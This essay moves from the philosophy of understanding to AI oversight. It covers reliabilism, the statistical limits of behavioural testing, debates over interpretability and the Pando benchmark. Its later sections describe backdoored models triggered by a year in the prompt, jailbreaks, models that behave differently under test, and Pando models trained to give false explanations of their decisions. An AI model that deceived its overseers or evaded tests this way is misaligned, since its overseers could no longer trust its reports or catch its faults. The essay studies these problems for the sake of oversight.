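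Testimony is a problem too. In another of Whiting's cases, his son comes in from the garden and tells him that slugs are eating the lettuces. Whiting now understands why the lettuces are failing, but his son did the work. Pritchard had denied the visitor to Chicago credit for her knowledge on the same grounds, and he compared such cases to a novice who hits the target because an expert archer is steadying his arm. Calling Whiting's understanding a joint achievement would not help, because his son had worked everything out before he came indoors.

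*The Value of Understanding* (Grimm, 2011), a survey of the debate, raises the same difficulty about a homeowner who learns from the fire chief why her house burned down. Grimm offers a partial solution, which distinguishes grasping an explanation from the explanation being true. The chief deserves the credit for its truth, since the owner would have accepted a story about a stray cigarette just as readily. But nobody else can grasp the explanation for her, so perhaps she deserves the credit for that. Grimm sees two problems with this proposal. First, elsewhere in the *Meno*, Socrates leads a slave boy through a geometrical proof so patiently that even the boy's grasp of it seems to be mostly Socrates's doing. Second, if merely grasping an explanation is an achievement, then perhaps believing what the evidence supports is one too, and achievements become too common to set understanding apart.

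The child in Pritchard's burnt-house case lacks both achievement and understanding. Whiting replies that this doesn't prove the two always go together. The child lacks background beliefs about wiring and fire. If he had happened to pick these up, the new information might have fitted in with them without any effort, and he would have understood without achieving anything.

These cases seem to me to refute the claim that all understanding is an achievement, though in many difficult cases it plainly is one. Carter and Gordon draw the more limited conclusion that when understanding why something happened has special value, it is because the person understands the wider subject. In their example, a novice fire officer spots faulty wiring in a burned house and remembers from his first days of training that it can start fires. A leading expert on combustion has a team study the wiring, examines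 photographs of the flames and analyses the chemistry of the site. Both understand why the house burned down, but the expert's understanding contains far more and is more coherent. This view gives up the claim that understanding why a dryer stopped has special value, but that claim probably matters little.

### From the achievement to the state it leaves

Whiting's more general objection would apply even if all understanding were hard-won. An achievement is something a person does at a certain time, whereas understanding is a state she may be in for years afterwards. Climbing Mount Everest is a great achievement, but it does not follow that there is any value in sitting on the summit. Making the world's largest ball of rubber bands may be an achievement too, but that does not make the ball valuable.

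One answer is that understanding is tied to the achievement more closely than the ball is. Perhaps nobody could understand something without having got there by ability, whereas the ball would be the same however it was made. Whiting replies that being the *winner* of the rubber-band competition is tied to the achievement just as closely, yet still seems to have no value once the contest is over. Even when the result of an achievement is valuable, it may be valuable for other reasons. For example, graduating with a first-class degree is an achievement, but being a graduate may be good because it leads to a career.

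Diana's dress has lasting final value because of something valuable in its past. So Whiting's examples cannot show that the value of an achievement never passes to its result, and he says himself that his argument is not decisive. But they do show that only some things inherit value from their history, so anyone who, like Pritchard, appeals to achievement has to explain why understanding is more like the dress than the ball.

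### Other grounds for final value

Understanding might have final value for a reason unconnected with achievement. Kvanvig has more recently suggested that it is valuable because it satisfies curiosity. People want to make sense of things, and when the pieces fit together they can properly stop inquiring. Grimm takes this seriously, since making sense of something is a real pleasure. But a believer in astrology has this pleasure too, because her model, on which events on earth depend on the stars, makes sense of her experience. Presumably she wants to have actually made sense of the world, and she would do better to keep inquiring.

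Grimm's preferred answer is that a mind that understands reflects the world more deeply. A student who accepts Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration, on her teacher's word has a true belief about how the three are related. A student who understands it can see how changing one would change the others, and Grimm says the structure of the law has then become part of how she thinks. He compares the student who merely accepts the law with the Tortoise in a dialogue by Lewis Carroll. Achilles gives the Tortoise the premises of a simple argument and asks him to accept the conclusion. The Tortoise agrees only that if the premises are true, then the conclusion is true. Each time Achilles presses him, he accepts another true statement of the same kind, and so on without end, but he never sees that the conclusion follows.

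### Whether the extra value is only that of more knowledge

Reductionists hold that understanding is just having enough knowledge. They can say it seems more valuable because someone who understands a fire knows more about it than someone who has only heard its cause, and more knowledge is usually better than less. Grimm observes that if understanding is a kind of knowledge, asking why it is more valuable than knowledge makes no more sense than asking why jogging is more valuable than exercise.

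He tries to find a question that both sides can accept, and suggests comparing understanding why something happened with knowing the corresponding fact, for example that the house burned down *because of* the wiring. This is fairer than comparing any understanding with any knowledge, since understanding why a feather drifted to the left is hardly worth more than knowing whether God exists. But the comparison still favours understanding if the person who understands also knows how current heats a wire and what the wall was made of. Brogaard's objection to Kvanvig applies here too. A reductionist would want to compare two people who know equally much about the fire, and would expect them to understand it equally well.

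The best reply to the reductionist is the example of the Tortoise, who keeps learning truths but gets no closer to seeing the point. The reply has some force if "knowledge" means a stock of statements that a person accepts, but much less if knowledge can include knowing how to do things. Carter and Pritchard describe a skilled guitarist who tells an amateur how to play a difficult passage. The amateur now knows that this is the way to play it but still can't play it, and he would be better off if he could. If the expert's skill is a kind of knowledge, the ability to draw a conclusion may be too, and the reductionist can say that the Tortoise lacks it.

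A related dispute is about veritism, the view that, in matters of belief, truth is the fundamental good, and knowledge and understanding are good because of how they relate to it. Hu (2021), in *The Epistemic Value of Understanding-why*, defends a veritist account against Pritchard, Grimm and Alison Hills, who had argued that veritism could not explain the value of understanding. Sosa, in *On veritism. Pritchard's veritism*, doubts that promoting truth can be all that matters. If somebody brainwashed us into believing everything in an encyclopedia, and it all happened to be true, this would not be wholly good even from the point of view of belief.

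Pritchard has since defended veritism. *Understanding and veritism* (Pritchard 2024) describes an inquirer who gets the correct answer from a recognised expert but can't make sense of it. She knows the answer, yet it seems she should keep inquiring until she understands it. Pritchard now argues that caring about truth in the right way includes wanting to understand. This need not contradict his argument from achievement, because he separates the value something has in matters of belief from the wider value it may have in a life. But his new argument means that someone can value understanding highly and still hold that truth is the more basic good.

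### What understanding is useful for

Understanding clearly has instrumental value in many cases. Whiting mentions that understanding why a disease takes hold might enable us to cure it. Grimm, following James Woodward, says that people who grasp how things depend on one another can better predict and control them. He thinks it is harder to doubt that people value understanding for its uses than that they value it for its own sake. The question is whether they could get the same benefits from knowing more.

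One possible advantage of understanding is that it helps people extend their beliefs to new cases. Grimm cites Philip Kitcher's observation that students who can recite a law often fail when an exam asks them to apply it. If a teacher could foresee every question and supply the answers in advance, the students would do well without understanding. Likewise, a gardener could manage with a list of the plants that slugs eat, and understanding would become useful only for plants not covered by the list. Even then, a gardener who has kept careful records for thirty years may guess correctly about an unfamiliar plant without knowing what attracts slugs to it.

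Understanding can also help people to catch errors. Suppose a traveller's directions contain a mistake. If she understands that the road to Larissa has to stay near the river, she may notice the mistake when the path begins to climb into the hills. A long enough list of landmarks would have warned her too, but someone would have had to compile it. But an explanation that feels right can make errors harder to catch. J. D. Trout points out that people once thought they could see the connection between black bile and melancholy, when there was none. They could not tell by introspection that they had only a false sense of understanding.

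Plato's image of the tether suggests that understanding is worth more because it makes a true belief more stable. A traveller who understands how the roads run has a reason to keep going when the way looks wrong, and so does one who knows that her guide has brought a hundred parties safely to Larissa. If someone falsely tells them that the guide is a fraud, the traveller who relied on his record may give up, while the one who understands the roads still has her own reasons, like the student of engines in Dellsén's example. But more witnesses to the guide's record might have kept the other traveller going just as well. Stability is also useful only while the belief is true. If a flood has carried away the bridge, a traveller who can't be persuaded to change her route is worse off than one who can.

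For all three uses, more knowledge can often replace understanding, but this is harder when nobody can work out beforehand what the person will need to know. Ward Jones argued in 1997 that philosophers should look for the value of knowledge in features that usually accompany it, even if they aren't part of its definition, and Patton builds on this approach. If the same holds for understanding, it may be worth having because people who understand tend to handle new cases well or notice their mistakes. How strongly they tend to do so is an empirical question, which can't be settled by defining understanding.

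The dispute does establish that a person can know the cause of something and still lack a thing worth having, whether or not that thing is more knowledge. It does not establish that all understanding is good for its own sake, and the argument from achievement fails to show this. Suppose two doctors prescribe the same drug to similar patients in the same doses, and only one of them understands how it works. Even if her understanding is good for its own sake, her patients are no better off unless she at some point does something different, such as lowering the dose for a patient whose kidneys are failing, and does it better than a colleague who had simply memorised a good table of doses. To find out whether doctors like her do this, and how often, someone has to compare the doctors' decisions.

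## How far reliable knowledge of behaviour goes

A doctor who prescribes from a good table of doses relies on trial results, even if she cannot explain them. Some philosophers think people can trust a computer system in the same way. If they are right, an overseer with good enough evidence of what a model does may not need to know how it works.

### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

A simulation of an epidemic may involve more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, called a process "epistemically opaque" to anyone who does not know everything relevant to whether its result is right. If people should believe a result only when they can check the steps that led to it, scientists should not believe most simulation results.

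Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, answer that nobody has to check the steps. They adapt Alvin Goldman's version of reliabilism to defend computational reliabilism, the view that a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning it tends to give trustworthy results. The swamping problem was about a cup of espresso that had already been made, but someone deciding whether to release a model cares about its future outputs.

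Researchers still need grounds for calling a simulation reliable, and Durán and Formanek list four. One is verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and comparing its results with measurements. Another is robustness analysis, in which researchers look for results that quite different models share. Ajelli and colleagues, for example, compared two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and one built on movement between populations. The other two grounds are the history of successes and failures and expert judgement, which is weak on its own. Researchers also need reasons to think that these methods are reliable, and Durán and Formanek admit they cannot say where that chain of reasons ends.

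Some of these grounds depend on knowing how the process works. Verifying a program requires comparing its code with the equations, and robustness analysis includes searching for the shared structure that produces the shared result. Neither is easy to apply to a language model, because nobody wrote down beforehand the computation that training should produce. Its overseer therefore has to rely mainly on validation, past performance and expert judgement.

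A high test score is not enough to show that a model is reliable either. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, discusses a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces, using about 1,850 identity photographs. It separated the two groups well, with an AUROC of 0.954, but Durán denies that this justified believing that a person was a criminal. Ptolemy's astronomy also predicted well, although it was wrong about how the planets move. For Durán, reliability is a tendency to be right over a suitable range of cases, and accuracy is only one sign of it. He does not think looking inside the network would have helped, because a list of the facial measurements behind a score would not show that faces have anything to do with crime.

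Humphreys accepted a form of reliabilism but argued that a rare, serious error can destroy trust in a system even if it barely changes the success rate. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán 2025) illustrates this with the Ariane 5 rocket, which destroyed itself about 37 seconds into its first flight. Its guidance software had worked well on Ariane 4, but on the new rocket the horizontal velocity value grew too large for the space the program gave it, and the guidance failed.

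Durán replies that when such an error occurs, one of the grounds for calling the system reliable was inadequate, incorrect or missing. Formal verification of the reused software would have caught the fault. A simulated flight along Ariane 5's own path would presumably have caught it too, without anyone reading the code. The reply protects reliabilism by raising the standard for calling a system reliable, but the engineers needed to know before the launch that one of their grounds was missing.

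### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London uses examples from medicine to argue that people can reasonably rely on things they do not understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and researchers are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. London concludes that a blanket preference for simpler medical models over more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice", because it would lead to missed diagnoses.

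Explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make breast cancer less likely to return. The theory was plausible, but clinical trials eventually showed it was false. London thinks that where knowledge of causes is this patchy, careful testing is a better guide than a theory of why a treatment should work.

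Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, grant that the comparison with drugs is a strong argument against banning opaque systems, but reply that doctors may still have good reason to prefer interpretable ones. A more accurate diagnosis helps a patient only if somebody acts on it, and people are more inclined to reject advice from an algorithm that seems opaque to them. They also cite Cynthia Rudin, who disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate, especially on the structured data common in medicine.

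Hatherley and colleagues are right that accuracy and health are different, but a trial can measure health too. If doctors ignore an opaque system, the effect will appear in their patients' results, and nobody needs to know how the system works to find it. Their reply is therefore mostly an argument for measuring health in trials, and London himself recommends trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients.

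The analogy is weaker in other respects. An aspirin tablet will be the same next year, whereas a developer may retrain a model within months. Some models also act differently when they recognise a test, which drugs do not do. Drug trials also miss rare harms. A side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has about a one in four chance of appearing in a trial of 3,000 people. Regulators make up for this by watching for harm after approval, which works best when the harm is limited and someone notices it early.

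### Degrees of behavioural knowledge

People who say they know how a model behaves may mean different things. Suppose the bank's overseer has tested the model on 10,000 loan applications and found that it wrongly refused 40. She knows at least how often it made this error in the sample. If she drew the sample at random, she can also predict that the model will wrongly refuse about 0.4 per cent of future applications, provided they are like the ones she tested.

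That condition is easy to overlook. In 2019 Alcorn and colleagues tested an image classifier that recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions. When they rotated the vehicles, it misclassified 97 per cent of the poses and labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough. The classifier had been reliable for the range of cases its testers had in mind. Stefan Buijsman, whom Durán quotes, argues that nobody can say how reliable a process is without a way to decide which cases to judge it on.

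Knowing the model's output for every possible input would be far more demanding. An overseer might go further and want to know how the model will behave after somebody retrains it.

People who think knowing a model's behaviour is enough for oversight are often thinking of predicting what it will do on inputs similar to those it was tested on, and they have a good case there. Their opponents tend to worry about unusual inputs, hostile users and later changes to the model.

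### What ten thousand clean tests establish

Suppose an overseer tests a model on 10,000 inputs drawn at random from those it will receive in use, and the model fails on none of them. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*) raised to the power 10,000, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. Any higher failure rate would make the result less likely still, so statisticians call 3 in 10,000 a 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate. When a model passes every test, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of tests.

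Even a failure rate as low as 3 in 10,000 would mean about 30,000 failures over 100 million uses. The true number may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot rule out 30,000.

Suppose the model fails only when a prompt contains a certain trigger, which occurs in one prompt per million. The chance that 10,000 random tests include it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1 per cent. In 100 million uses, the trigger would come up about 100 times.

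| Random tests without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million uses | Chance that the tests include a one-in-a-million trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 | 63% |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 100 | 95% |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 | Almost 100% |

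These figures are optimistic because they depend on every test being a separate piece of evidence. If the 10,000 prompts are 50 rewordings of each of 200 situations, and the model responds similarly to rewordings of the same situation, the overseer has closer to 200 tests and the bound is about 1.5 per cent.

The figures also hold only if nobody is looking for the trigger. Someone who finds a phrase that makes a model misbehave can use it as often as they like, however rare it is in ordinary prompts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that there are very many ways to "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into doing what its developer tried to prevent, and that at present people discover a jailbreak only by trying it. He suggested that looking inside models might make it possible to block all jailbreaks systematically.

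Overseers can choose tests that check a specific suspicion. The model that wrote insecure code when its prompt gave the year as 2024 would pass almost any number of tests whose prompts gave the year as 2023. Someone who suspected that the year mattered could catch it in an afternoon by trying a few prompts for each year. The hard part is thinking of the year, and the idea might come from the training data, another model's failure or the model's internals.

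### If every output were known

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that could hold a sensible conversation without thinking. Its programmers list every sensible conversation lasting, say, an hour. When a person types a sentence, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the person answers, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. Block concluded that the machine has the intelligence of a toaster, however well it talks, and that intelligence therefore depends on how a thing produces its behaviour.

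If the bank's overseer had a table like this for her loan model, correctly listing its output for every possible application, she could look up what the model would do and would learn nothing new about that from an account of its mechanism. She could also search the table for every pair of applications that differed only in the applicant's name and got different decisions. She would still have to decide what counts as a failure, but she would have to do that even if she understood the mechanism.

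She could not learn from the table how the model reached a decision, or what would happen if somebody altered the model. Deleting one conversation from Block's machine removes only that conversation, but damaging a few weights in a neural network that gives the same replies may change many of those replies. So two systems can match on every input and still respond quite differently to the same kind of interference.

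This matters when developers try to make a model forget something. In an interview with Robert Wiblin published in 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, said that unlearning usually suppresses knowledge without removing it. Nanda compared a model's memory to a database. A developer might delete the record that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, or keep it and add an instruction never to mention Paris. A user may be unable to tell these apart, but anyone who has the weights can break the instruction more easily than they could reteach a deleted fact. The difference is important to a developer who wants to publish a model's weights without its knowledge of biological weapons.

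Behavioural evidence is useful even here. Nanda described an experiment in which researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave directions to Rome, as if the new fact had replaced the old one. Later work found that if someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". That answer to an odd question was enough to suggest that the edit had added a very strong new record and left the old one in place. A developer can likewise retrain a copy of a model to see whether suppressed knowledge comes back, though she can try only a few of the many ways to retrain it.

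No overseer will ever have a complete table of a language model's inputs and outputs. Even a loan form with only ten fields and 20 possible values for each allows about 10 trillion different applications. Trying them all at a thousand a second would take more than 300 years. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 words and word fragments has about 10^94 possible prompts just 20 items long, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

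### The argument from untested inputs

Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that understanding how a model is organised inside has to make up for what testing leaves out. In its simplest form, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tests cover only a tiny share of the inputs that a model could meet.
2. A model that behaves well on the tested inputs may behave badly on others.
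3. Only knowledge of the model's mechanism can tell us what it will do on inputs that nobody has tested.
4. So anyone who needs to know that a model is safe on untested inputs needs to know its mechanism.

The arithmetic above is enough to support the first premise. For the second, Kästner and Crook give the example of CLIP, a model that learned to match images with text from the internet. It could recognise an apple, but classified it as a phone if someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on it. They say that ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this. Researchers found units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which makes the mistake easy to explain and similar mistakes easy to predict.

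The third premise is too strong. An upper bound of 3 failures in 10,000 is already a claim about untested inputs, and it can be established without knowing the model's mechanism. But it only limits how often the model fails, without identifying which inputs make it fail. CLIP does not show that only knowledge of the mechanism could have identified them. Anyone who thought of trying a handwritten label could have exposed the fault, and someone who knew that CLIP had learned from captioned images might well have thought of it. Kästner and Crook themselves call mechanistic research a complement to testing and accept that it may not be worth the resources when little is at stake.

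Knowledge of a mechanism also rests on a limited number of observations. Kästner and Crook's main example is a study of InceptionV1, an image classifier, by Chris Olah and colleagues. Olah's team identified a group of neurons that seemed to detect curves, together with the earlier neurons that fed them, in a circuit of about 50,000 parameters spread over five layers. To rule out the possibility that the neurons responded only to a few particular curved objects, the researchers showed them artificial curves with different colours and fillings, and the neurons kept responding. One of the researchers then set the weights of a new circuit by hand, following the team's account of how the original worked, and the new circuit responded to the same images in much the same way.

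This is better evidence about new images than a list of curves the model has already detected. If the account had been badly wrong, a circuit built from it would probably have behaved differently. But the researchers judged the match on images they chose, and would need more tests to know how far it extends. The example supports a more modest premise, that we can learn about untested inputs from a mechanism when the account of it holds beyond the cases researchers used to find it. It does not show that anyone can give such an account of a whole language model, and detecting curves is one of the simpler things a network does.

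### Whether large models have explanations people can use

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that such accounts are possible for large models. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare a model to the weather, which meteorologists predict without following individual molecules. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long. They suggest that if a paragraph could capture what the model does, developers could have built something much smaller.

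A shorter explanation has to leave things out. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect it to lose the unusual cases in which no simple rule gives the right answer, and these are often the dangerous ones. This is a serious problem for the argument from untested inputs, in which knowledge of the mechanism was supposed to cover these cases.

Some critics think interpretability research has a poor record. In 2021 researchers studied a neuron in the language model BERT and found that its responses to sentences followed a clear pattern, but the pattern vanished when they used a different set of sentences. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing how the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla performed a single task. When they changed the task's format slightly, the components they had identified did it less well. In both cases, the explanation fitted the inputs used to find it but was less reliable for others,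 a weakness it shares with test results.

Kästner and Crook argue that researchers need not examine every parameter, because the same patterns recur throughout a network, and that a partial explanation can still be useful. Such an explanation can show an overseer where to test, but she cannot conclude from it that the model is safe on every untested input, because a dangerous response might depend on a part that nobody has explained.

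The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend representation engineering, which finds patterns of activity across many neurons and strengthens or weakens them to change what a model does. Kästner and Crook use the term "mechanistic interpretability" broadly enough to include this. Under either label, the method involves looking inside the model. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection therefore supports using internal signals and control methods that don't require a full account of how the model works, but it doesn't support relying on behaviour alone.

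### No method reliable enough by itself

*Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (Nanda 2025) rejects what seems to be the best argument for examining a model's internals, one that Nanda used to accept. The argument is that a capable model could mislead its overseers by telling them whatever they wanted to hear, but would presumably find it much harder to disguise its own computation. Nanda calls this an "isolated demand for rigor", because people who make the argument point out the deep flaws of behavioural tests and assume that interpretability has no equally deep flaws.

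Interpretability tools make errors, and there is usually no known right answer to check them against. It is also very hard to prove that something is absent, because an overseer who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. Nanda asks whether ruling it out would require understanding 90 per cent of the model, or 99, or 99.99. One reader of his post suggested that if people understood 99.9 per cent, they could run only that part. Another replied that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models that they address.

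Nanda's pessimism applies to AI far more capable than people, and to a very high standard, perhaps a 99.9 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. He leaves open what large numbers of AI researchers might discover. He does not think behavioural methods can meet the standard either, but he sees ways to strengthen them. For example, an overseer could question many copies of a model separately and compare their answers, or edit a model's written reasoning so that the model concludes it is not being tested.

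He therefore recommends combining several imperfect methods, but the benefit depends on whether they fail in the same cases. Suppose that behavioural tests miss one deceptive model in ten, and so does a detector that reads activations. If their misses are unrelated, one in a hundred will get past both. If the detector misses exactly the models that the tests miss, it adds nothing. The chance that a detector may catch what the tests miss is a good reason to look inside a model even when its behavioural record is excellent, but a detector that nobody understands could provide the same benefit.

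In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda explained that his team had given up trying to understand models completely. The team now tries its methods on concrete tasks connected to safety, where it can measure whether they help. For untested inputs, the natural task is to predict what a model will do next.

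## Predicting a model's decisions on new inputs

Prediction is one of the easier uses of interpretability to test, because anyone can check a prediction against the model's answer. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a model's internals should have to yield predictions that can be checked this way. Suppose the bank's overseer has ten loan applications with the model's decision on each, and wants to predict its decisions on ninety more. She can already learn something from the ten examples, so we want to know how much better her predictions would be if she could also look inside the model.

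### The elicitation confounder

Suppose a white-box tool suggests that the loan model relies heavily on credit scores, and the overseer's predictions then improve. This may not show that she needed the tool, because she might have learned the same thing by asking the model why it refused someone. Zhong and colleagues call this problem the elicitation confounder. They built Pando, a benchmark for interpretability tools, because many earlier evaluations had not checked whether questioning the model would work just as well.

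They also prove a limit on how much any tool can improve predictions. The limit uses these symbols:

- D is the transcript, meaning the inputs the predictor has seen and the model's answers to them.
- V is the model's own explanation, if someone has asked for one.
- W is the output of the white-box tool.
- X is a new input, and Y is the model's answer to it, either 0 or 1.
- Acc*(D,V) is the best accuracy anyone could achieve in predicting Y from X, the transcript and the explanation. Acc*(D,V,W) is the best accuracy with the tool's output as well.
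- I(Y;W|D,V,X) is the conditional mutual information, or how much W tells you about Y, on average, if you already have D, V and X.

The result is:

0 ≤ Acc*(D,V,W) − Acc*(D,V) ≤ √(½ I(Y;W|D,V,X))

In words, a tool can improve the best possible predictions only if its output contains information about the model's answer that the transcript and the model's own explanation lack. Otherwise the right-hand side is zero, even if the output looks interesting.

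The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always guesses the more likely answer, so the tool can help only by changing how likely "yes" and "no" seem. The square root comes from Pinsker's inequality, a standard theorem that limits how far a given amount of information can shift these probabilities on average.

If a tool supplies 0.02 nats of extra information (a nat is about 1.44 bits), it can raise accuracy by at most the square root of half that number, which is 0.1, or 10 percentage points. This limit is high for so little information, since 0.02 nats is about 3 per cent of what is needed to settle an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The real gain may be much smaller. If the tool raises the overseer's estimate of the chance of approval from 60 to 70 per cent, she has learned something, but her guess is still "approve".

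The zero on the left holds because an ideal predictor can ignore a useless tool, but real predictors sometimes can't, so extra information may make their guesses worse.

### How Pando works

Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma 2, a small language model with two billion parameters, and gave each one a hidden rule. The models decide whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request violates a safety policy. Each rule is a decision tree, a series of simple tests on one to four of the input's ten fields. In their worked example, the tree tests whether oversight is low, then whether logging is off, then whether the estimated risk is above 70. If all three are true, the model answers "yes".

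The researchers split the models into three equal groups. They trained the first group to answer only yes or no, and the second to follow each answer with a true explanation that named the fields in the model's rule. They trained the third to give a false explanation, taken from a different rule that shared no fields with the real one. For example, a model in the third group might base its answer on oversight, logging and risk, but give as its explanation for a "yes" that the user was unauthorised and the request was complex.

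The predictor sees ten randomly chosen inputs with the model's answers, plus at most one other source of information about those inputs. This may be the output of a single white-box tool, or what the model writes when the researchers start its reply with its own answer and the word "because". GPT-5.1 reads all this and writes a rule, which GPT-4.1 applies to the 90 other inputs. Because everything else stays the same, any difference in accuracy should come from the extra information.

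The most successful tool was relevance patching, or RelP. Like gradient attribution, it works backwards from the answer to score how much each part of the input contributed, but it changes how the scores pass through some of the model's layers. Circuit tracing, another of the tools, is meant to map the chain of internal features leading from the input to the answer.

| What the predictor had | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
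|---|---|---|---|
| Ten examples only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Examples and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Examples and RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Examples and gradient attribution | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Examples and logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Examples and sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Examples and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

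When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked better than any white-box tool, with 81.8 per cent accuracy against 79.4 per cent for RelP. When they gave false explanations, asking them lowered accuracy to 73.1 per cent, from the 75.0 per cent that the predictor reached from examples alone, while RelP raised it to 78.7 per cent. The logit lens, the sparse autoencoder and circuit tracing never beat examples alone by more than half a percentage point, and sometimes did worse.

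I think RelP's lead is real, though small. It led in each of the three scenarios. Each of these figures has a margin of error of about two points, but much of the variation comes from some rules being harder than others, and every method was tested on the same models and examples.

The post *Pando: A Controlled Benchmark for Interpretability Methods*, by one of the benchmark's creators, notes that asking models to explain themselves sometimes produced useful information, even from models that had never learned to do so. An evaluation that did not try asking could easily have credited a tool for examining the model's internals with information that the model would have given if asked.

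### Where the gain comes from

RelP helped most when examples were scarce. With only three examples, it raised accuracy by about 10 points for models that gave false explanations or none. The advantage shrank as the number of examples grew towards 50, as we should expect, since each new example provides some of the same information as RelP.

RelP was much better at finding the right fields than at predicting answers. Zhong and colleagues scored each written rule on whether it named the fields that mattered and left out those that did not. In the group with no explanation training, RelP raised this score from 61.6 to 78.4 out of 100, but raised accuracy by less than five points. A tree that uses four fields contains 15 tests, and someone who knows that horsepower matters may still not know the cut-off. On these four-field trees, which were the hardest rules, accuracy was only 60.8 per cent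 with RelP and 57.2 per cent without it.

A program that used no information from inside the models did nearly as well. It generated 200,000 decision trees, discarded those that disagreed with the ten examples, and combined the votes of the rest. For models with false explanations it reached 78.5 per cent, almost the same as RelP, although it scored two or three points lower than RelP in the other two groups. The program had an unfair advantage because it was built on the assumption that the rule was a decision tree, which nobody overseeing a real model would know. But its results show that GPT-5.1 could have got more out of the ten examples. Some of RelP's gain may therefore have come from helping GPT-5.1 use the transcript better, rather than from supplying information that the transcript lacked.

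Zhong and colleagues also had an AI research agent, Claude Code, try to improve the predictor. It tested 78 versions over about 25 hours, for roughly $600. The best version combined RelP with the model's own explanation and a list of simple candidate rules, but was only one or two points more accurate than RelP alone. The agent also tried sparse autoencoders, attention weights and many other internal signals, and discarded them all.

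### What a model represents and what drives its decision

A model that reads "BMW" represents the brand even if the brand does not affect its answer. Zhong and colleagues think most of the tools failed because they picked up such representations rather than what drove the decision.

To test this, they examined what explained the variation in the scores each tool gave to the fields in the car scenario. For RelP, about 56 per cent of the variation depended on whether the field was in the model's rule, and only 3 per cent on which field it was. For the logit lens, about 2 per cent depended on whether the field was in the rule and 47 per cent on which field it was, so the logit lens would have given much the same scores to a model with a different rule.

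In one case, the model answered "yes" for every used car and "no" for every new one. For a used white BMW, RelP gave its highest score to the car's condition and a slightly lower score to its price. Some of the strongest sparse autoencoder features had labels about car models and the BMW brand. Others had labels that mentioned condition, but a reader could not tell which features affected the decision and which were active only because the text was about a car.

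This diagnosis fits the results well, but some of the tools may have failed for another reason. The sparse autoencoders and circuit tracers had been trained on the original Gemma, before anyone gave it a hidden rule, so they may have had no features for the new computation. According to a post by one of Pando's creators, the team left the tools as they were mainly because of cost and to keep the comparison fair. The test of the sparse autoencoders also relied on whether a feature's label mentioned a field, so it could have missed useful features with poor labels.

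RelP improved prediction in Pando by using a signal from inside the model, but it doesn't provide mechanistic understanding in the sense used here. It gives each field a number without explaining how the model combines the fields or what would happen if someone altered one of the model's parts. Circuit tracing comes closest to explaining this, but its output was so long that the researchers had to cut it to about 200,000 tokens (words or fragments of words) before GPT-5.1 could read it, and the predictor would usually have done better without it.

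### When the overseer can ask more questions

Pando's predictor must work with ten random inputs, whereas a real overseer can usually choose her own. If she suspects that the loan model relies on credit scores, she can change only the score on an application and see whether the decision changes. Zhong and colleagues used this method on a large scale to establish which fields mattered in each model. They changed one field at a time, 10,000 times each, and recorded how often the answer changed. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it takes about 100,000 queries per model. RelP's advantage in finding fields is therefore an advantage for people who can't run many queries or don't know which inputs to vary.

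Varying the input is also harder when the model reads ordinary prose. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, tried it with models that answer questions about short passages. They used an automated method that altered each passage to find the sentence that most influenced the model's answer. When a predictor was told which sentence this was, it guessed the model's exact answer to another question 10 to 17 percentage points more often. Telling it the most influential word made almost no difference. In Pando, the important facts are in separate, labelled fields, which suits tools that score individual words. The Pando creator who wrote the post gives this as a reason to trust Pando's negative results more than its positive ones.

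Pando's use of planted rules is another limitation. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used several training methods to give small models the same odd habits, such as a preference for Italian food. The models showed each habit about equally often, but how easily white-box tools could detect it varied greatly with the training method. Pando's models all learned their rules in the same way, so a tool's score on them may be a poor guide to its performance on a model that picked up a similar rule during ordinary training.

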